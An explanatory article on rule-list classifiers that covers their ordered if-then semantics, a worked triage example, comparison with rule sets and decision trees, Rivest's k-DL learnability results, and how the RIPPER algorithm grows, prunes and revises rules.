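# Rule-list classifiers: how ordered if-then-else rules are learned and read, and whether they explain themselves

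## What a rule list is and how it makes a prediction

A rule list is a classifier, a procedure that uses a description of a case to assign it to one of a fixed number of classes. It consists of if-then rules in a fixed order. To classify a case, the classifier checks the rules in order until the "if" part of one matches the case, and the "then" part of that rule is the prediction. Many researchers use the older name, decision list. People can write rule lists by hand, but most of the interest is in lists that a machine-learning program learns from past cases whose classes are known, such as patients with their diagnoses or defendants who were or were not arrested again.

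Rule lists suit tabular data, with one row per case and one column per feature, where each feature (age, blood pressure, number of prior offences) means something to the reader. Their main appeal is that a finished list can be only a few lines long. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, ranks logical models like these among the most popular in its field, because their statements give human-understandable reasons for each prediction. But Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, studied other rule-based models and left lists out because they consider explaining them intrinsically difficult. The disagreement has a lot to do with the order of the rules.

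### Conditions, antecedents and rules

The smallest part of a list is a condition, a test on one feature, such as "fever = yes" or "age at least 60". Logicians call it a literal. The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent, a set of conditions that must all hold. A rule pairs an antecedent with a class.

The last rule in the list, the default rule, has no conditions, so it matches everything and every case receives a class. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its formal definition by making the final antecedent, the "if" part of the rule, empty.

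The prediction procedure is short:

1. Start with the first rule.
2. Compare its conditions with the case. If they all hold, return the rule's class and stop.
3. If any condition fails, move to the next rule and repeat step 2.
4. On reaching the default rule, return its class.

A rule fires when the procedure stops at it. Exactly one rule fires on each case, even when the case satisfies the antecedents of several rules.

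Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, gave the definition that later work follows. A list L is a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), where each fⱼ is a conjunction of conditions, each vⱼ is 0 or 1, and fᵣ is always true. For a case x, L(x) = vⱼ, where j is the smallest index for which fⱼ(x) = 1. As Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) explain in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, this means the i-th rule supplies the prediction only if its antecedent, fᵢ, is true and the first i − 1 antecedents are all false. The text of the i-th rule doesn't include the requirement that the earlier antecedents be false.

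### A triage list

Suppose an emergency department sorts patients into "urgent" and "routine" using three yes-or-no features: chest pain, low blood pressure and fever. An invented list for the purpose (it has no medical standing) might run:

1. If chest pain and low blood pressure, then urgent.
2. Else if no fever, then routine.
3. Else urgent.

It has three rules and three conditions. Four patients arrive.

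| Patient | Chest pain | Low blood pressure | Fever | Rule that fires | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | 2 | routine |
| B | no | yes | yes | 3 | urgent |
| C | yes | yes | yes | 1 | urgent |
| D | yes | yes | no | 1 | urgent |

Rule 1 requires both chest pain and low blood pressure. Patient A has chest pain, but their blood pressure is not low, so rule 1 does not apply. Rule 2 applies because A has no fever, and A is classified as routine. Neither rule applies to patient B, who has a fever and no chest pain, so B gets the default prediction. Patient C meets both conditions of rule 1, so the procedure stops there without checking for fever.

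Patient D is the instructive one. D has chest pain and low blood pressure, so rule 1 fires and the prediction is urgent. But D also has no fever. Anyone who copied rule 2 out of the list and pinned it to the wall, "if no fever, then routine", would send D to the waiting room. As a free-standing statement rule 2 is false. What it means in its place is:

*If not (chest pain and low blood pressure), and no fever, then routine.*

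The "else" means that the conditions of the rule above it were not all met, so the patient lacks chest pain, low blood pressure, or both. The default rule has no printed conditions, but it applies only when both rules above it have failed. It therefore covers only patients who have a fever and do not have both chest pain and low blood pressure.

The three features have only eight possible combinations, so one can check the effect of rule order on all of them. Rule 1 fires on two of the eight, rule 2 on three and rule 3 on three. Swapping rules 1 and 2 changes the prediction for only one combination, patient D's, from urgent to routine. The chest-pain rule then doesn't affect any prediction, because every patient who still reaches it would be classified as urgent by default.

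The meaning of a later rule depends on the rules before it. Clark and Boswell showed this in *Rule Induction with CN2* (1991) with a list that begins "if feathers = yes then class = bird" and continues "else if legs = two then class = human". Birds also have two legs, so the second rule is wrong without the first. Rules further down a list have more of these unstated conditions. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) printed a list learned from medical records whose third rule predicts diabetes from two conditions, one on body mass index and one on age. Written out in full, with the two earlier antecedents negated, the rule has six conditions.

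Someone who classifies a single patient from the top of the list has already rejected the earlier rules by the time they reach a later one, so the negations take no extra work. Judging one rule from the middle of the list is harder, because the reader must also account for all the rules before it. Clark and Boswell thought this a significant disadvantage, since experts generally have to validate learned rules before anyone uses them, and that becomes difficult for a rule far down a long list.

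### Rule sets and decision trees

An obvious remedy is to drop the order and use a rule set, or decision set, in which each rule can be read on its own. But the rules may then contradict each other. Without their order, rules 1 and 2 of the triage list both apply to patient D, and they predict different classes. Siala and colleagues call this negative overlap. A rule list avoids the problem because it uses only the first rule that matches, but a rule set needs another way to choose between conflicting predictions.

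There are several ways to resolve conflicts between rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues define a decision set so that a case matching one rule gets that rule's class, a case matching none gets a default class, and a case matching several goes to a tie-breaking function chosen by the user. In their experiments, the tie went to the rule with the best F1 score on the training data, a measure that combines how often a rule is right when it matches with how much of its class it matches. The default or the tie-break settled between 14% and 22% of predictions. Clark and Boswell instead recorded how many training examples of each class each rule matched, added up the counts for all the rules that a case matched, and predicted the class with the largest total. For example, a large, beaked, two-legged, feathered, non-flying creature matches two rules for "bird", with counts of 13 and 20 birds and no elephants,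 and one rule for "elephant", with 2 birds and 10 elephants. The totals are 35 for bird and 10 for elephant, so the creature is classified as a bird.

Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, argue that breaking ties by rank implicitly reintroduces an order among the rules. In their example, one rule gives flights in winter snow a 0.72 probability of delay, and another gives evening flights from large hubs 0.35. An evening flight from a large hub in winter snow matches both. If the method prefers whichever rule scored better in training, the second rule means "0.35, unless a higher-ranked rule also applies", but the reader can't see from the printed rules which ones rank higher, as they could in a rule list. This seems a fair criticism of ranking schemes, though it does not apply to rule sets in which rules cannot conflict.

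Rules cannot conflict when they all predict the same class and the default predicts the other. The triage list can be rewritten this way: urgent if chest pain and low blood pressure; urgent if fever; otherwise routine. This version gives the same answer as the original on all eight combinations of symptoms, and each rule is true when read alone. However, a reader who wants to know why a patient is routine has to negate every rule for urgent.

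The order of two rules matters only if they predict different classes. In some learned lists, every rule above the default predicts the same class. Mata and colleagues report one such list for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes if there are juvenile felonies and the current charge is a felony, else yes if there are no juvenile misdemeanours and more than three prior offences, else no. Swapping the first two rules would not change any prediction, because both predict yes.

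Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, concluded that lists and sets each give up some comprehensibility, because a rule in a list depends on the rules before it and a set needs a way to resolve conflicts between rules. Clark and Boswell later ran ordered and unordered versions of the same learning program on twelve datasets. The unordered rules were on average 2 percentage points more accurate, but there were about twice as many of them, so these results don't settle which form is better either.

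A decision tree is also closely related to a rule list. It starts with a single test, and each possible result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a class. As Rivest described the difference, a tree may continue on both the "true" and "false" branches, while in a list the "true" branch always ends in an answer and only the "false" branch continues. A list is therefore a one-sided tree, except that each of its tests may combine several conditions, while a tree usually tests one feature at a time.

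Every case follows exactly one path through a tree, so no two leaves apply to it. The path to a leaf contains all the conditions that govern it, so a reader can take out a single path and still have a true statement, which isn't possible with rule 2 of the triage list. The drawback is repetition. A triage tree that begins with chest pain has to test for fever in two places, once for patients without chest pain and once for patients who have chest pain but not low blood pressure. Yang and van Leeuwen note that some conditions on a path may serve only to keep the tree well formed, which makes the extracted rule longer than it needs to be. Writing out each path as a rule turns any tree into a list, but *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (2024) points out that a tree of the same depth cannot always reproduce a list.

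### From Rivest to RIPPER

Programs that reason with if-then rules are older than the rule list. In the 1980s, builders of expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, were already using learning programs to produce those rules from examples. Rivest defined the ordered version as a class of models, called decision lists, in 1987. He suggested thinking of a decision list as "giving the general pattern with exceptions", with the exceptions early in the list and the general patterns late. In the triage list, the general pattern is that patients without fever are routine, and the exceptions are those with both chest pain and low blood pressure.

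Rivest wanted to know which kinds of concept a program can learn efficiently from examples, and he proved that lists with a fixed limit on the number of conditions per rule are among them. His algorithm looked for a list that agreed with every training example. Real records contain mistakes, and learning from such noisy examples was one of the problems he left open.

Clark and Niblett, at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, addressed the practical side of that problem with CN2 in 1989. Their program searches for an antecedent that covers many examples of one class and few of the others, adds the resulting rule to the end of the list, removes the examples it covers and repeats the process. It accepts rules that misclassify some of the training data, and uses a statistical test to reject patterns that could easily have arisen by chance. The default rule predicts the most common class in the training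 data. Clark and Niblett described the output as a version of Rivest's decision lists.

Rule lists were already eight years old when William Cohen of AT&T Bell Laboratories introduced RIPPER in *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995), though he is sometimes credited with inventing them. RIPPER is a learning algorithm that could handle hundreds of thousands of noisy examples, and Cohen built it by improving a method that Fürnkranz and Widmer had published the year before. He used the term "rule sets". With several classes, RIPPER learns rules for the rarest class first, then for the next rarest, and leaves the most common as the default. Order matters between the classes but not among the rules for any one class, so Yang and van Leeuwen call the result an ordered list of rule sets.

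### Two meanings of "interpretable"

People who call rule lists interpretable may mean either of two things. The first is that a person can follow the whole model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this simulatability, meaning that a reader can take in the entire model at once and work through every step from input to prediction in reasonable time. Lipton adds that a model's form does not guarantee simulatability, and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even in a large tree, a single path may be short, but in a long rule list, a case that reaches the default rule must first be checked against every rule above it.

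The second claim is that the rule that fired is an adequate reason for the individual prediction. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, judge interpretability by this standard. They compare the model's justification for a prediction with a smallest set of the case's feature values that guarantees the same prediction, and they count the model as not interpretable if its justification can be arbitrarily larger than that set. A printed rule can also leave out part of the reason. Patient A was routine because rule 2 fired, and the only condition printed in rule 2 is the absence of fever, but Patient D had no fever either and was urgent. The triage list meets the first standard, since anyone can follow it from top to bottom in a few seconds, but its second rule falls short of the second standard.

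## What rule lists can express, and what makes them long

The triage list is easy to follow because it has only three rules. Some patterns need many rules even though they can be stated in one sentence. *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* (2019) distinguishes a list's size, the number of rules, from its width, the largest number of conditions in any one rule.

Rivest defined k-DL as the set of functions that a list can represent when its width is at most k, meaning that no antecedent has more than k conditions. A function here assigns yes or no to every combination of n yes-or-no features. The triage list has at most two conditions per rule, so its function belongs to 2-DL. Without a limit on width, lists can represent every function, because each combination of features can have its own rule. With 20 features, though, that method can take more than half a million rules.

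### What k-DL contains

Rivest showed that k-DL can express any function that can be written in any of three older forms. The first, k-DNF (disjunctive normal form), joins conjunctions with "or", and each conjunction has at most k conditions. For example, "urgent if (chest pain and low blood pressure) or fever" is in 2-DNF. The second, k-CNF (conjunctive normal form), joins clauses with "and", and each clause is an "or" of at most k conditions. The third is a decision tree of depth k, in which no path has more than k tests.

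A rule list can express a k-DNF formula with one rule per conjunction, each predicting yes, and a default rule that predicts no. The list predicts yes exactly when at least one conjunction holds.

To turn a k-CNF formula into a rule list, we can write its opposite as a list and then swap yes and no in every rule. The opposite is in k-DNF, because a k-CNF formula is false exactly when every condition in one of its clauses fails. Swapping the predictions gives back the original function without changing any antecedent. For example, the same triage function, written as "(chest pain or fever) and (low blood pressure or fever)", becomes "if no chest pain and no fever, then routine; else if no low blood pressure and no fever, then routine; else urgent".

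In a tree, each path to a "yes" leaf is a conjunction of at most k conditions. Joining those paths with "or" gives a k-DNF formula, which becomes a rule list by the construction in the first proof.

Rivest also tried to prove that k-DL is strictly larger, meaning that for every k below n (with at least three features) it has functions that are in neither k-DNF nor k-CNF. The result is true, but his proof relied on a false claim about prime implicants. An implicant is a conjunction that guarantees the answer yes, and it is prime if dropping any one condition loses the guarantee. Rivest claimed that a function with a prime implicant of t conditions can't be in k-DNF for any k below t.

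Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, refuted the claim with a function of five features that is in 3-DNF but has a prime implicant of four conditions. The formula "(v and w and x) or (not v and y and z)" is such a function. Each of its two terms has three conditions. If w, x, y and z all hold, the answer is yes whatever v is, but if any of the four is dropped, the answer is no longer guaranteed.

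Kohavi and Benson fixed this by considering only essential prime implicants, those that cover at least one case no other prime implicant covers. A DNF formula can't avoid these, so their length does set a minimum for k. They then proved a stronger result than Rivest's, that 2-DL alone contains functions that are in neither j-DNF nor j-CNF for any j below n.

Their function returns the value of the first feature, but reverses it when all the other features are yes. Take ten features. When the first is no, only one case gets the answer yes, the case in which the other nine are all yes. Changing any one of its ten features changes the answer, so a conjunction that covers this case without covering a "no" case must have all ten conditions. The case with ten yeses rules out shorter CNF clauses in the same way. A rule list needs only two conditions per rule:

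- nine rules of the form "if the first feature is yes and feature i is no, then yes", one for each other feature;
- "else if the first feature is yes, then no";
- nine rules of the form "else if feature i is no, then no";
- "else yes".

This proves Rivest's result for every k from two upwards, and a four-rule list with single conditions proves it for k = 1. The example also shows that limiting the number of conditions per rule can make a list longer. This list has 20 rules, but four are enough if rules can have up to ten conditions: "if all ten are yes, then no; else if the first is yes, then yes; else if the other nine are yes, then yes; else no".

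### Finding a list that fits the examples

Rivest's learning algorithm builds a list from the top down:

1. If no examples remain, stop.
2. Search the antecedents of at most k conditions for one that matches at least one remaining example and whose matches all have the same label. If there is none, report that no list in k-DL fits the data, and stop.
3. Add a rule with that antecedent and label to the end of the list.
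4. Delete the examples that the rule matches, and return to step 1.

Suppose the examples are patients A to D from the triage table, with k = 1. B, C and D have low blood pressure and are all urgent, so "if low blood pressure, then urgent" can be the first rule. Only A remains, and the default rule classifies A as routine.

The algorithm is greedy, which means that it never revisits a choice. Even so, an early choice can't leave it stuck later if some list L in k-DL fits all the examples. At any stage, L also fits the examples that remain. The first rule in L that matches any of them fires on every remaining example it matches, because no earlier rule in L matches a remaining example. Those examples must all have the rule's label, so its antecedent passes the test in step 2. The algorithm may choose a different antecedent, but it always has at least one available.

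A list that fits every example can still represent the wrong function. The two-rule list above fits all four patients but disagrees with the triage list on three of the eight possible combinations. Rivest therefore used polynomial learnability, a standard that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1984. Whatever distribution the examples come from, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a function that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially with n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

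The proof counts the possible lists. Let N be the number of antecedents with at most k conditions, which grows roughly as nᵏ. Each antecedent is absent from the list, present with the prediction yes, or present with the prediction no, and the rules can come in any order. There are therefore at most 3ᴺ × N! lists to consider. A list with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding up this probability over all the lists shows that m examples are enough when

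m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln(3ᴺ × N!) + ln(1/δ)).

For fixed k, the right-hand side is polynomial in n, and so is the running time, because the algorithm checks at most N antecedents for each rule. The numbers can still be large. With 20 features and k = 2, N is 801, and the formula requires about 54,000 examples to reach 10% error with 95% confidence. With k = 5, N is 583,569. *Privately Learning Decision Lists and a Differentially Private Winnow* (2026) gives a learner for k-DL under differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record has much effect on the output. The learner's sample bound also grows roughly as the number of features to the power k.

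Noise can stop the algorithm or lengthen its list. Suppose a fifth patient has the same features as A but is labeled urgent. Every antecedent matches both patients or neither, so no rule can separate them, and the algorithm halts without a list. A wrong label on a patient with unusual features may instead force it to add a rule for that one patient. Later learners such as RIPPER avoid these problems by accepting rules that misclassify some examples.

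### How many examples a short list needs

Rivest's count allows a list to use every possible antecedent. Short lists need much less data, and *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) quantifies how much less by bounding the VC dimension of rule lists. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. It equals the size of the largest set of cases for which the class can reproduce every possible assignment of labels. A class with a high VC dimension can fit accidental patterns more easily, so its accuracy on a sample is a less reliable guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

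For lists with at most r rules above the default, at most k conditions per rule and d yes-or-no features, they proved that the VC dimension is at most

r × k × log₂(2ed/k) + 2,

where e is about 2.718. It can be as high as r × k × log₂(d/(k × r^(1/k))), in both cases rounding down. Their conditions test only whether a feature is yes, so a test for "no fever" needs a feature of its own.

With 40 features, four rules and two conditions per rule, these formulas give an upper bound of 56 and a lower bound of 26. With 400 features, the upper bound rises only to 82, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The upper bound grows almost in proportion to the number of rules and to the number of conditions per rule. Without a limit on the number of rules, the dimension is about equal to the number of antecedents in the pool, which is about 820 for 40 features and two conditions.

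The number of rows needed to choose among short lists doesn't depend on the size of the full dataset. Pellegrina and Vandin used this fact to build an algorithm that learns from a sample. In the 40-feature example, their formula gives a sample size of about 40,000 random rows, whether the full table has a million rows or a billion. With 95% confidence, the best list on the sample then has a loss (its error rate plus a penalty for each rule) at most 1.25 percentage points above the best possible on the full table, if that best loss is 2.5% or lower. If the best loss is higher, the list's loss can be up to one and a half times the best. In their experiments, the gap was far smaller than these limits.

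These bounds concern how well a sample represents the full data. They don't imply that an accurate short list exists, and for some simple patterns no short list is accurate.

### Counting symptoms

Suppose a patient is urgent if at least three of six symptoms are present. A points score can express this in one line by giving one point per symptom and classifying the patient as urgent at three points or more. *MLIC* (2018), a paper on learning classification rules, notes that medicine and finance widely use checklists and scorecards of this kind, which compare the number of positive answers with a threshold.

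The direct translation into a rule list has one rule for each of the 20 sets of three symptoms. Each rule has three conditions and predicts urgent, and the default is routine. The list can also be written in terms of missing symptoms. A patient is routine if at least four of the six are missing, which gives 15 rules of four conditions, each predicting routine, and a default of urgent. Both lists contain 60 conditions.

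If every rule above the default predicts urgent, the list needs at least 20 such rules. A patient with exactly three symptoms needs a rule that requires all three, because a rule requiring only two would also match a patient with just those two. Each set of three symptoms therefore needs its own rule.

Mixing the two predictions makes the list shorter. Call the symptoms a to f:

1. If none of c, d, e and f, then routine.
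2. Else if a and b, then urgent.
3. Else if none of a, b, e and f, then routine.
4. Else if c and d, then urgent.
5. Else if none of a, b, c and d, then routine.
6. Else if e and f, then urgent.
7. Else if neither a nor b, then routine.
8. Else if neither c nor d, then routine.
9. Else if neither e nor f, then routine.
10. Else urgent.

Rule 2 is correct because rule 1 has already removed everyone who has no symptom besides a and b. After rule 6, no remaining patient has both symptoms from any of the pairs a–b, c–d and e–f, so a patient with three symptoms must have one from each pair. The list has nine rules above the default and 24 conditions. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) gives another example of how order can shorten a model. For one small dataset, the best rule set has size 11 and a rule list has size 7, counting every condition and prediction. But few readers would recognise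 "at least three of six" in the symptom list's ten lines, and rule 2 on its own wrongly suggests that two symptoms are enough.

Decision trees have the same problem. In *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023) trained a decision tree on data in which the answer was yes when at least three of five features were true. The tree had 19 splits.

The number of rules grows quickly with the number of symptoms. For "at least ten of twenty", the direct translation has 184,756 rules. Cleverer lists can be shorter, but they still grow quickly. Krause showed in *On the computational power of Boolean decision lists* that lists of polynomial length correspond to logic circuits with a small fixed number of layers. Other researchers had already proved that such circuits can't test for a majority unless their size grows faster than any polynomial.

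### A vote in which the first rule always wins

Counting is difficult for a rule list because later rules can't combine to overrule an earlier one. This is easiest to see when every rule has a single condition, as in "if chest pain, then urgent; else if no fever, then routine; else urgent". This list gives the same predictions as a weighted vote in which chest pain adds 4 points for urgent, no fever adds 2 for routine, and the default always adds 1 for urgent. A patient with chest pain and no fever has 5 points for urgent and 2 for routine. Without chest pain, the same patient would have 1 for urgent and 2 for routine.

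The construction works for any list of single-condition rules. The default gets a weight of 1, and the weight doubles at each step up the list. Each rule then outweighs all the later ones together, so the first rule that matches decides the vote. Klivans and Servedio, in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning of Decision Lists and Parities*, discuss a list that needs weights of roughly this size. The list finds the first feature that is yes and answers according to whether that feature's position is odd or even, so its predictions alternate from one rule to the next. When neighbouring rules agree, the weights don't have to double. If every rule predicts urgent and only the default predicts routine, the rules can all have the same weight.

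A symptom count is also a weighted vote, but with equal weights, and any three of the six symptoms are enough. No list of single-condition rules can reproduce it, because the first rule would have to settle the answer from one symptom, when the other five could still bring the total to three or leave it below. Two conditions aren't enough either, because the remaining four symptoms could still do the same. The count is therefore in 3-DL but not in 2-DL. Eiter, Ibaraki and Makino (1998), in *Decision Lists and Related Boolean Functions*, showed that single-condition lists can represent exactly those weighted votes that can also be written as a formula of "and", "or" and "not" in which each feature appears only once.

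A much shorter rule list can approximate a long one. *Testable Testing* (2026) uses the fact that truncating a list of single-condition rules after the first few causes little error if all combinations of features are equally likely. Each rule on a new feature decides half of the cases that reach it, so fewer than 1% remain undecided after seven rules. Real features are rarely so evenly distributed. If each rule tests for a rare symptom, most patients will match none of the seven.

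The length of a list also depends on which tests its rules may use. Rivest pointed out that his proof works for any tests, not only conjunctions, as long as they are quick to evaluate and their number is polynomial in n. If "at least three of these six symptoms" is allowed as a test, a list needs only one rule and a default to express the symptom count. Rosenberg and colleagues allowed tests like this in their formulas for the same reason, with medical checklists in mind.

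A list in k-DL may therefore still be too long for a person to read. The value of k limits the number of conditions in each rule, but the list can have hundreds of rules even with 20 features and k = 2. Rivest's algorithm isn't designed to keep the list short. He suggested choosing, at each step, the antecedent that accounts for the most remaining examples, but this doesn't guarantee the shortest list. Finding the shortest list that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every dataset unless P = NP.

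## How RIPPER learns rules

Like Rivest's algorithm, RIPPER (Repeated Incremental Pruning to Produce Error Reduction) builds rules one at a time by greedy search, but it shortens each rule as soon as the rule is complete. At the end, it checks whether any rule in the collection could be improved. It doesn't try to find the shortest list.

Pruning means deleting conditions or rules that fit only accidents of the training data, such as mislabelled cases. In reduced error pruning, an older method, the learner sets some of the data aside, grows an oversized rule set from the rest, and deletes conditions and rules one at a time until any further deletion would lower accuracy on the data it set aside.

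This improves accuracy, but it is very slow, and Fürnkranz (1997) outlines why in *Pruning Algorithms for Rule Learning*. If a fixed share of n examples is noise, and each noisy example needs its own rule, the oversized rule set has roughly n rules. At each step the learner compares about n possible deletions, and testing each one means checking about n examples against n rules. Reaching a sensible size takes about n steps, so the total work grows as n⁴, and doubling the data multiplies the time by 16.

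Reduced error pruning also works poorly for ordered rules. Pruning one branch of a decision tree doesn't affect the neighbouring branches, but deleting a condition from an early rule makes it match more cases, including some meant for later rules. Different later rules might then work better, but reduced error pruning can't add them because it can only delete.

Fürnkranz and Widmer dealt with both problems in *Incremental Reduced Error Pruning* (1994) by pruning each rule immediately after growing it. Their algorithm, IREP, then removes every example the pruned rule matches and learns the next rule from the rest. It never builds the oversized rule set, and its running time grows only as n log² n. Cohen wanted a fast rule learner, partly because people find rules relatively easy to understand, but he found that IREP, though fast, was often inaccurate. He changed how it scores rules during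 pruning and when it stops adding them, and called the result IREP\*. He then added a final round of revision to produce RIPPER.

### One class at a time

RIPPER starts with the rarest class. Suppose an emergency department has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 50 needed resuscitation, 200 were urgent and 750 were routine. RIPPER first learns rules that separate the 50 resuscitation patients (the positives) from everyone else (the negatives). It removes every patient those rules match, then learns rules that separate urgent patients from routine ones. Routine, the most common class, is the default.

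RIPPER also removes the patients whom the rules misclassify. If the resuscitation rules match 45 resuscitation patients and 5 urgent ones, it removes all 50 from the data. Later rules cannot correct the five mistakes, because an earlier rule will always match those patients first.

Before growing each rule, RIPPER randomly splits the remaining examples into a growing set (two thirds) and a pruning set (one third).

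### Growing a rule

RIPPER starts each rule with an empty antecedent, which matches everything, and adds one condition at a time. For a feature with named values, the candidate conditions are all those of the form "feature = value". For a numerical feature, they are "at most θ" and "at least θ" for every value θ that the feature takes in the training data.

It chooses the condition with the highest information gain, a measure from an earlier rule learner called FOIL. Weka's *Class JRip*, the documentation for a widely available version of RIPPER, writes the formula out:

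gain = p × (log(p/t) − log(P/T))

Before the condition is added, the rule matches T examples in the growing set, of which P are positive. Afterwards it matches t examples, of which p are positive. The part in brackets measures how much purer the matches have become, and multiplying by p gives a higher score to a condition that keeps many positives.

Suppose the rule currently matches 100 positives and 100 negatives, so P/T is 0.5. The table compares two candidate conditions, using base-2 logarithms.

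| Condition | Positives left | Negatives left | p/t | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 60 × 0.585 ≈ 35 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 30 × 1 = 30 |

RIPPER adds condition A, although B would have removed every negative at once. The rule now matches 60 positives and 20 negatives. If adding another condition would leave 45 positives and no negatives, that condition's gain is 45 × 0.415, or about 19. The finished rule would then cover 45 positives, whereas B alone would have covered 30. RIPPER stops adding conditions when the rule matches no negatives in the growing set.

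When a case has no value for a feature, RIPPER treats every condition on that feature as false. If nobody recorded whether a patient had a fever, then "fever = yes" and "fever = no" both fail for that patient. Cohen designed it this way to encourage the learner to pick out positives with tests that are known to succeed. In triage, this treatment also means that a patient with an almost empty record will probably reach the default rule and be classed as routine, the most common class.

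### Pruning a rule

A newly grown rule is usually too specific, because its last few conditions may only exclude a few mislabelled negatives. RIPPER therefore tests shorter versions on the pruning set. It can delete conditions only from the end, so a rule with conditions a, b and c can become "a and b" or just "a", but not "b and c".

IREP and RIPPER differ in how they score the versions. Let p and n now be the numbers of positives and negatives that a version matches in the pruning set, which contains P positives and N negatives in all. IREP's score is

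(p + (N − n)) / (P + N),

the share of the pruning set that the rule classifies correctly if it is the only rule. Since P and N are the same for every version, the ranking depends only on p − n. Cohen's replacement is

(p − n) / (p + n).

Cohen illustrated the difference with two rules. The first matches 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the second matches 1,000 positives and one negative. On IREP's score, the less accurate first rule ranks higher, because 2,000 − 1,000 is 1,000 and 1,000 − 1 is 999. On Cohen's score, the first rule gets 0.33 and the second gets 0.998.

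Du (2010) shows in *Iterative Optimization of Rule Sets* that Cohen's score equals 2p/(p + n) − 1, so it ranks rules exactly as precision does. Precision is p/(p + n), the share of a rule's matches that are positive, and Fürnkranz and Widmer had already tried it in a variant called IREP2. There may be few other options, since Fürnkranz and Flach showed in *An Analysis of Rule Evaluation Metrics* that all the commonly used scores for this kind of learner are equivalent either to precision or to a weighted difference between the positives and negatives that a rule covers. IREP used the difference, with equal weights, and RIPPER's score is equivalent to precision.

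A weakness of precision is that it ignores how much evidence supports a rule. A rule that matches one positive and no negatives in the pruning set scores 1, slightly more than a rule that matches 1,000 positives and one negative.

### Deciding when to stop

Each new rule for a class covers some of the remaining positive examples, and at some point those that remain are mostly noise. IREP, as Cohen implemented it, stopped when the latest rule was wrong on more than half of its matches in the pruning set. Cohen found that this often ended the search too early, especially when the correct rule set contained many small rules.

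Suppose each rule is right 70% of the time but matches only three examples in the pruning set. Each rule then has about a 22% chance of getting at least two of the three wrong and failing the test. If the true pattern needs ten such rules, the chance that at least one fails is about 91%, and a single failure ends the search.

RIPPER instead uses description length, the number of bits needed to write down the rules and then list the training examples that they get wrong. A rule is worth having if it shortens the list of errors by more than its own length. To specify k conditions out of n possible ones, Cohen's scheme charges

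k log₂(n/k) + (n − k) log₂(n/(n − k))

bits, plus the bits needed to state the number k, and then halves the total because features often overlap. With 100 possible conditions, a rule with two conditions costs about 8 bits.

Cohen's patent on the method, *Rule induction on large noisy data sets*, also gives the formula for the number of bits needed to list the errors. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them positive, a first rule that matches 40 positives and no negatives shortens this list by about 158 bits, far more than the rule itself takes to encode. If the next rule matches just one more positive, it shortens the list by about 4 bits but takes 8 to encode.

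RIPPER keeps adding rules, even ones that don't reduce the total, until the total is more than 64 bits above the lowest so far or no positives are left. In this example, it could add well over a dozen of the one-patient rules before stopping. The allowance may let it get past a few poor rules and find a good one. It then goes back through the rules, starting with the latest, and deletes any whose removal reduces the total. The figure of 64 seems to have been a practical choice, since Cohen gave no derivation for it.

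The code in Cohen's patent applies both the 64-bit description-length test and the 50% error test, although the paper reads as if the first had replaced the second. A rule that passes the description-length test still ends the search if its error rate is above 50%. So RIPPER may sometimes stop early for the reason Cohen identified.

### Revising the finished rules

IREP\* has to prune its first rule before it has any of the others. A condition that looked useful then may be unnecessary once the rest of the rules are in place, or the rule may overlap heavily with a later one. RIPPER therefore takes the rules for a class in the order in which it learned them and gives each one two competitors:

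- The replacement is a new rule, grown from an empty antecedent.
- The revision is the old rule with further conditions added.

RIPPER prunes both the replacement and the revision, this time scoring each by the error of the entire rule set on the pruning data when it takes the old rule's place. To choose between the original, the replacement and the revision, RIPPER puts each one into the rule set in turn, deletes any rules that now increase the description length, and keeps the version that gives the shortest total. A replacement can therefore be chosen because it makes another rule unnecessary.

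If the revised rules leave some positives uncovered, RIPPER learns more rules for them with IREP\*. It can repeat the whole revision. Cohen called the version that does this k times RIPPERk, and he got his best results with RIPPER2.

Cohen called this step optimization, but it considers only two alternatives per rule, both from the same greedy search. Unlike later exhaustive methods, it does not guarantee the best rule set. Ian Witten, a computer scientist who has taught the method, called the step "fiendishly complicated" and unprincipled in FutureLearn's *Generating good decision rules*, but said it works well and often produces remarkably small rule sets.

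### How to read the result

For the three-class emergency department, RIPPER might produce a list like this invented one:

1. If not breathing, then resuscitation.
2. Else if low blood pressure and confused, then resuscitation.
3. Else if chest pain, then urgent.
4. Else if fever and age at least 60, then urgent.
5. Else routine.

The rules for each class form one "or" statement, so they can come in any order within the class. For example, a patient needs resuscitation if they are not breathing, or if they are confused and have low blood pressure. The order of the classes does matter. If rule 3 came before rule 2, a confused patient with chest pain and low blood pressure would be classified as urgent instead of as needing resuscitation.

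This makes a RIPPER list easier to read than a list whose predictions alternate. To understand rule 4, a reader has to remember that rules 1 and 2 didn't apply, but can ignore rule 3, which predicts the same class. With only two classes, every rule above the default predicts the rarer class, and no rule depends on the ones before it.

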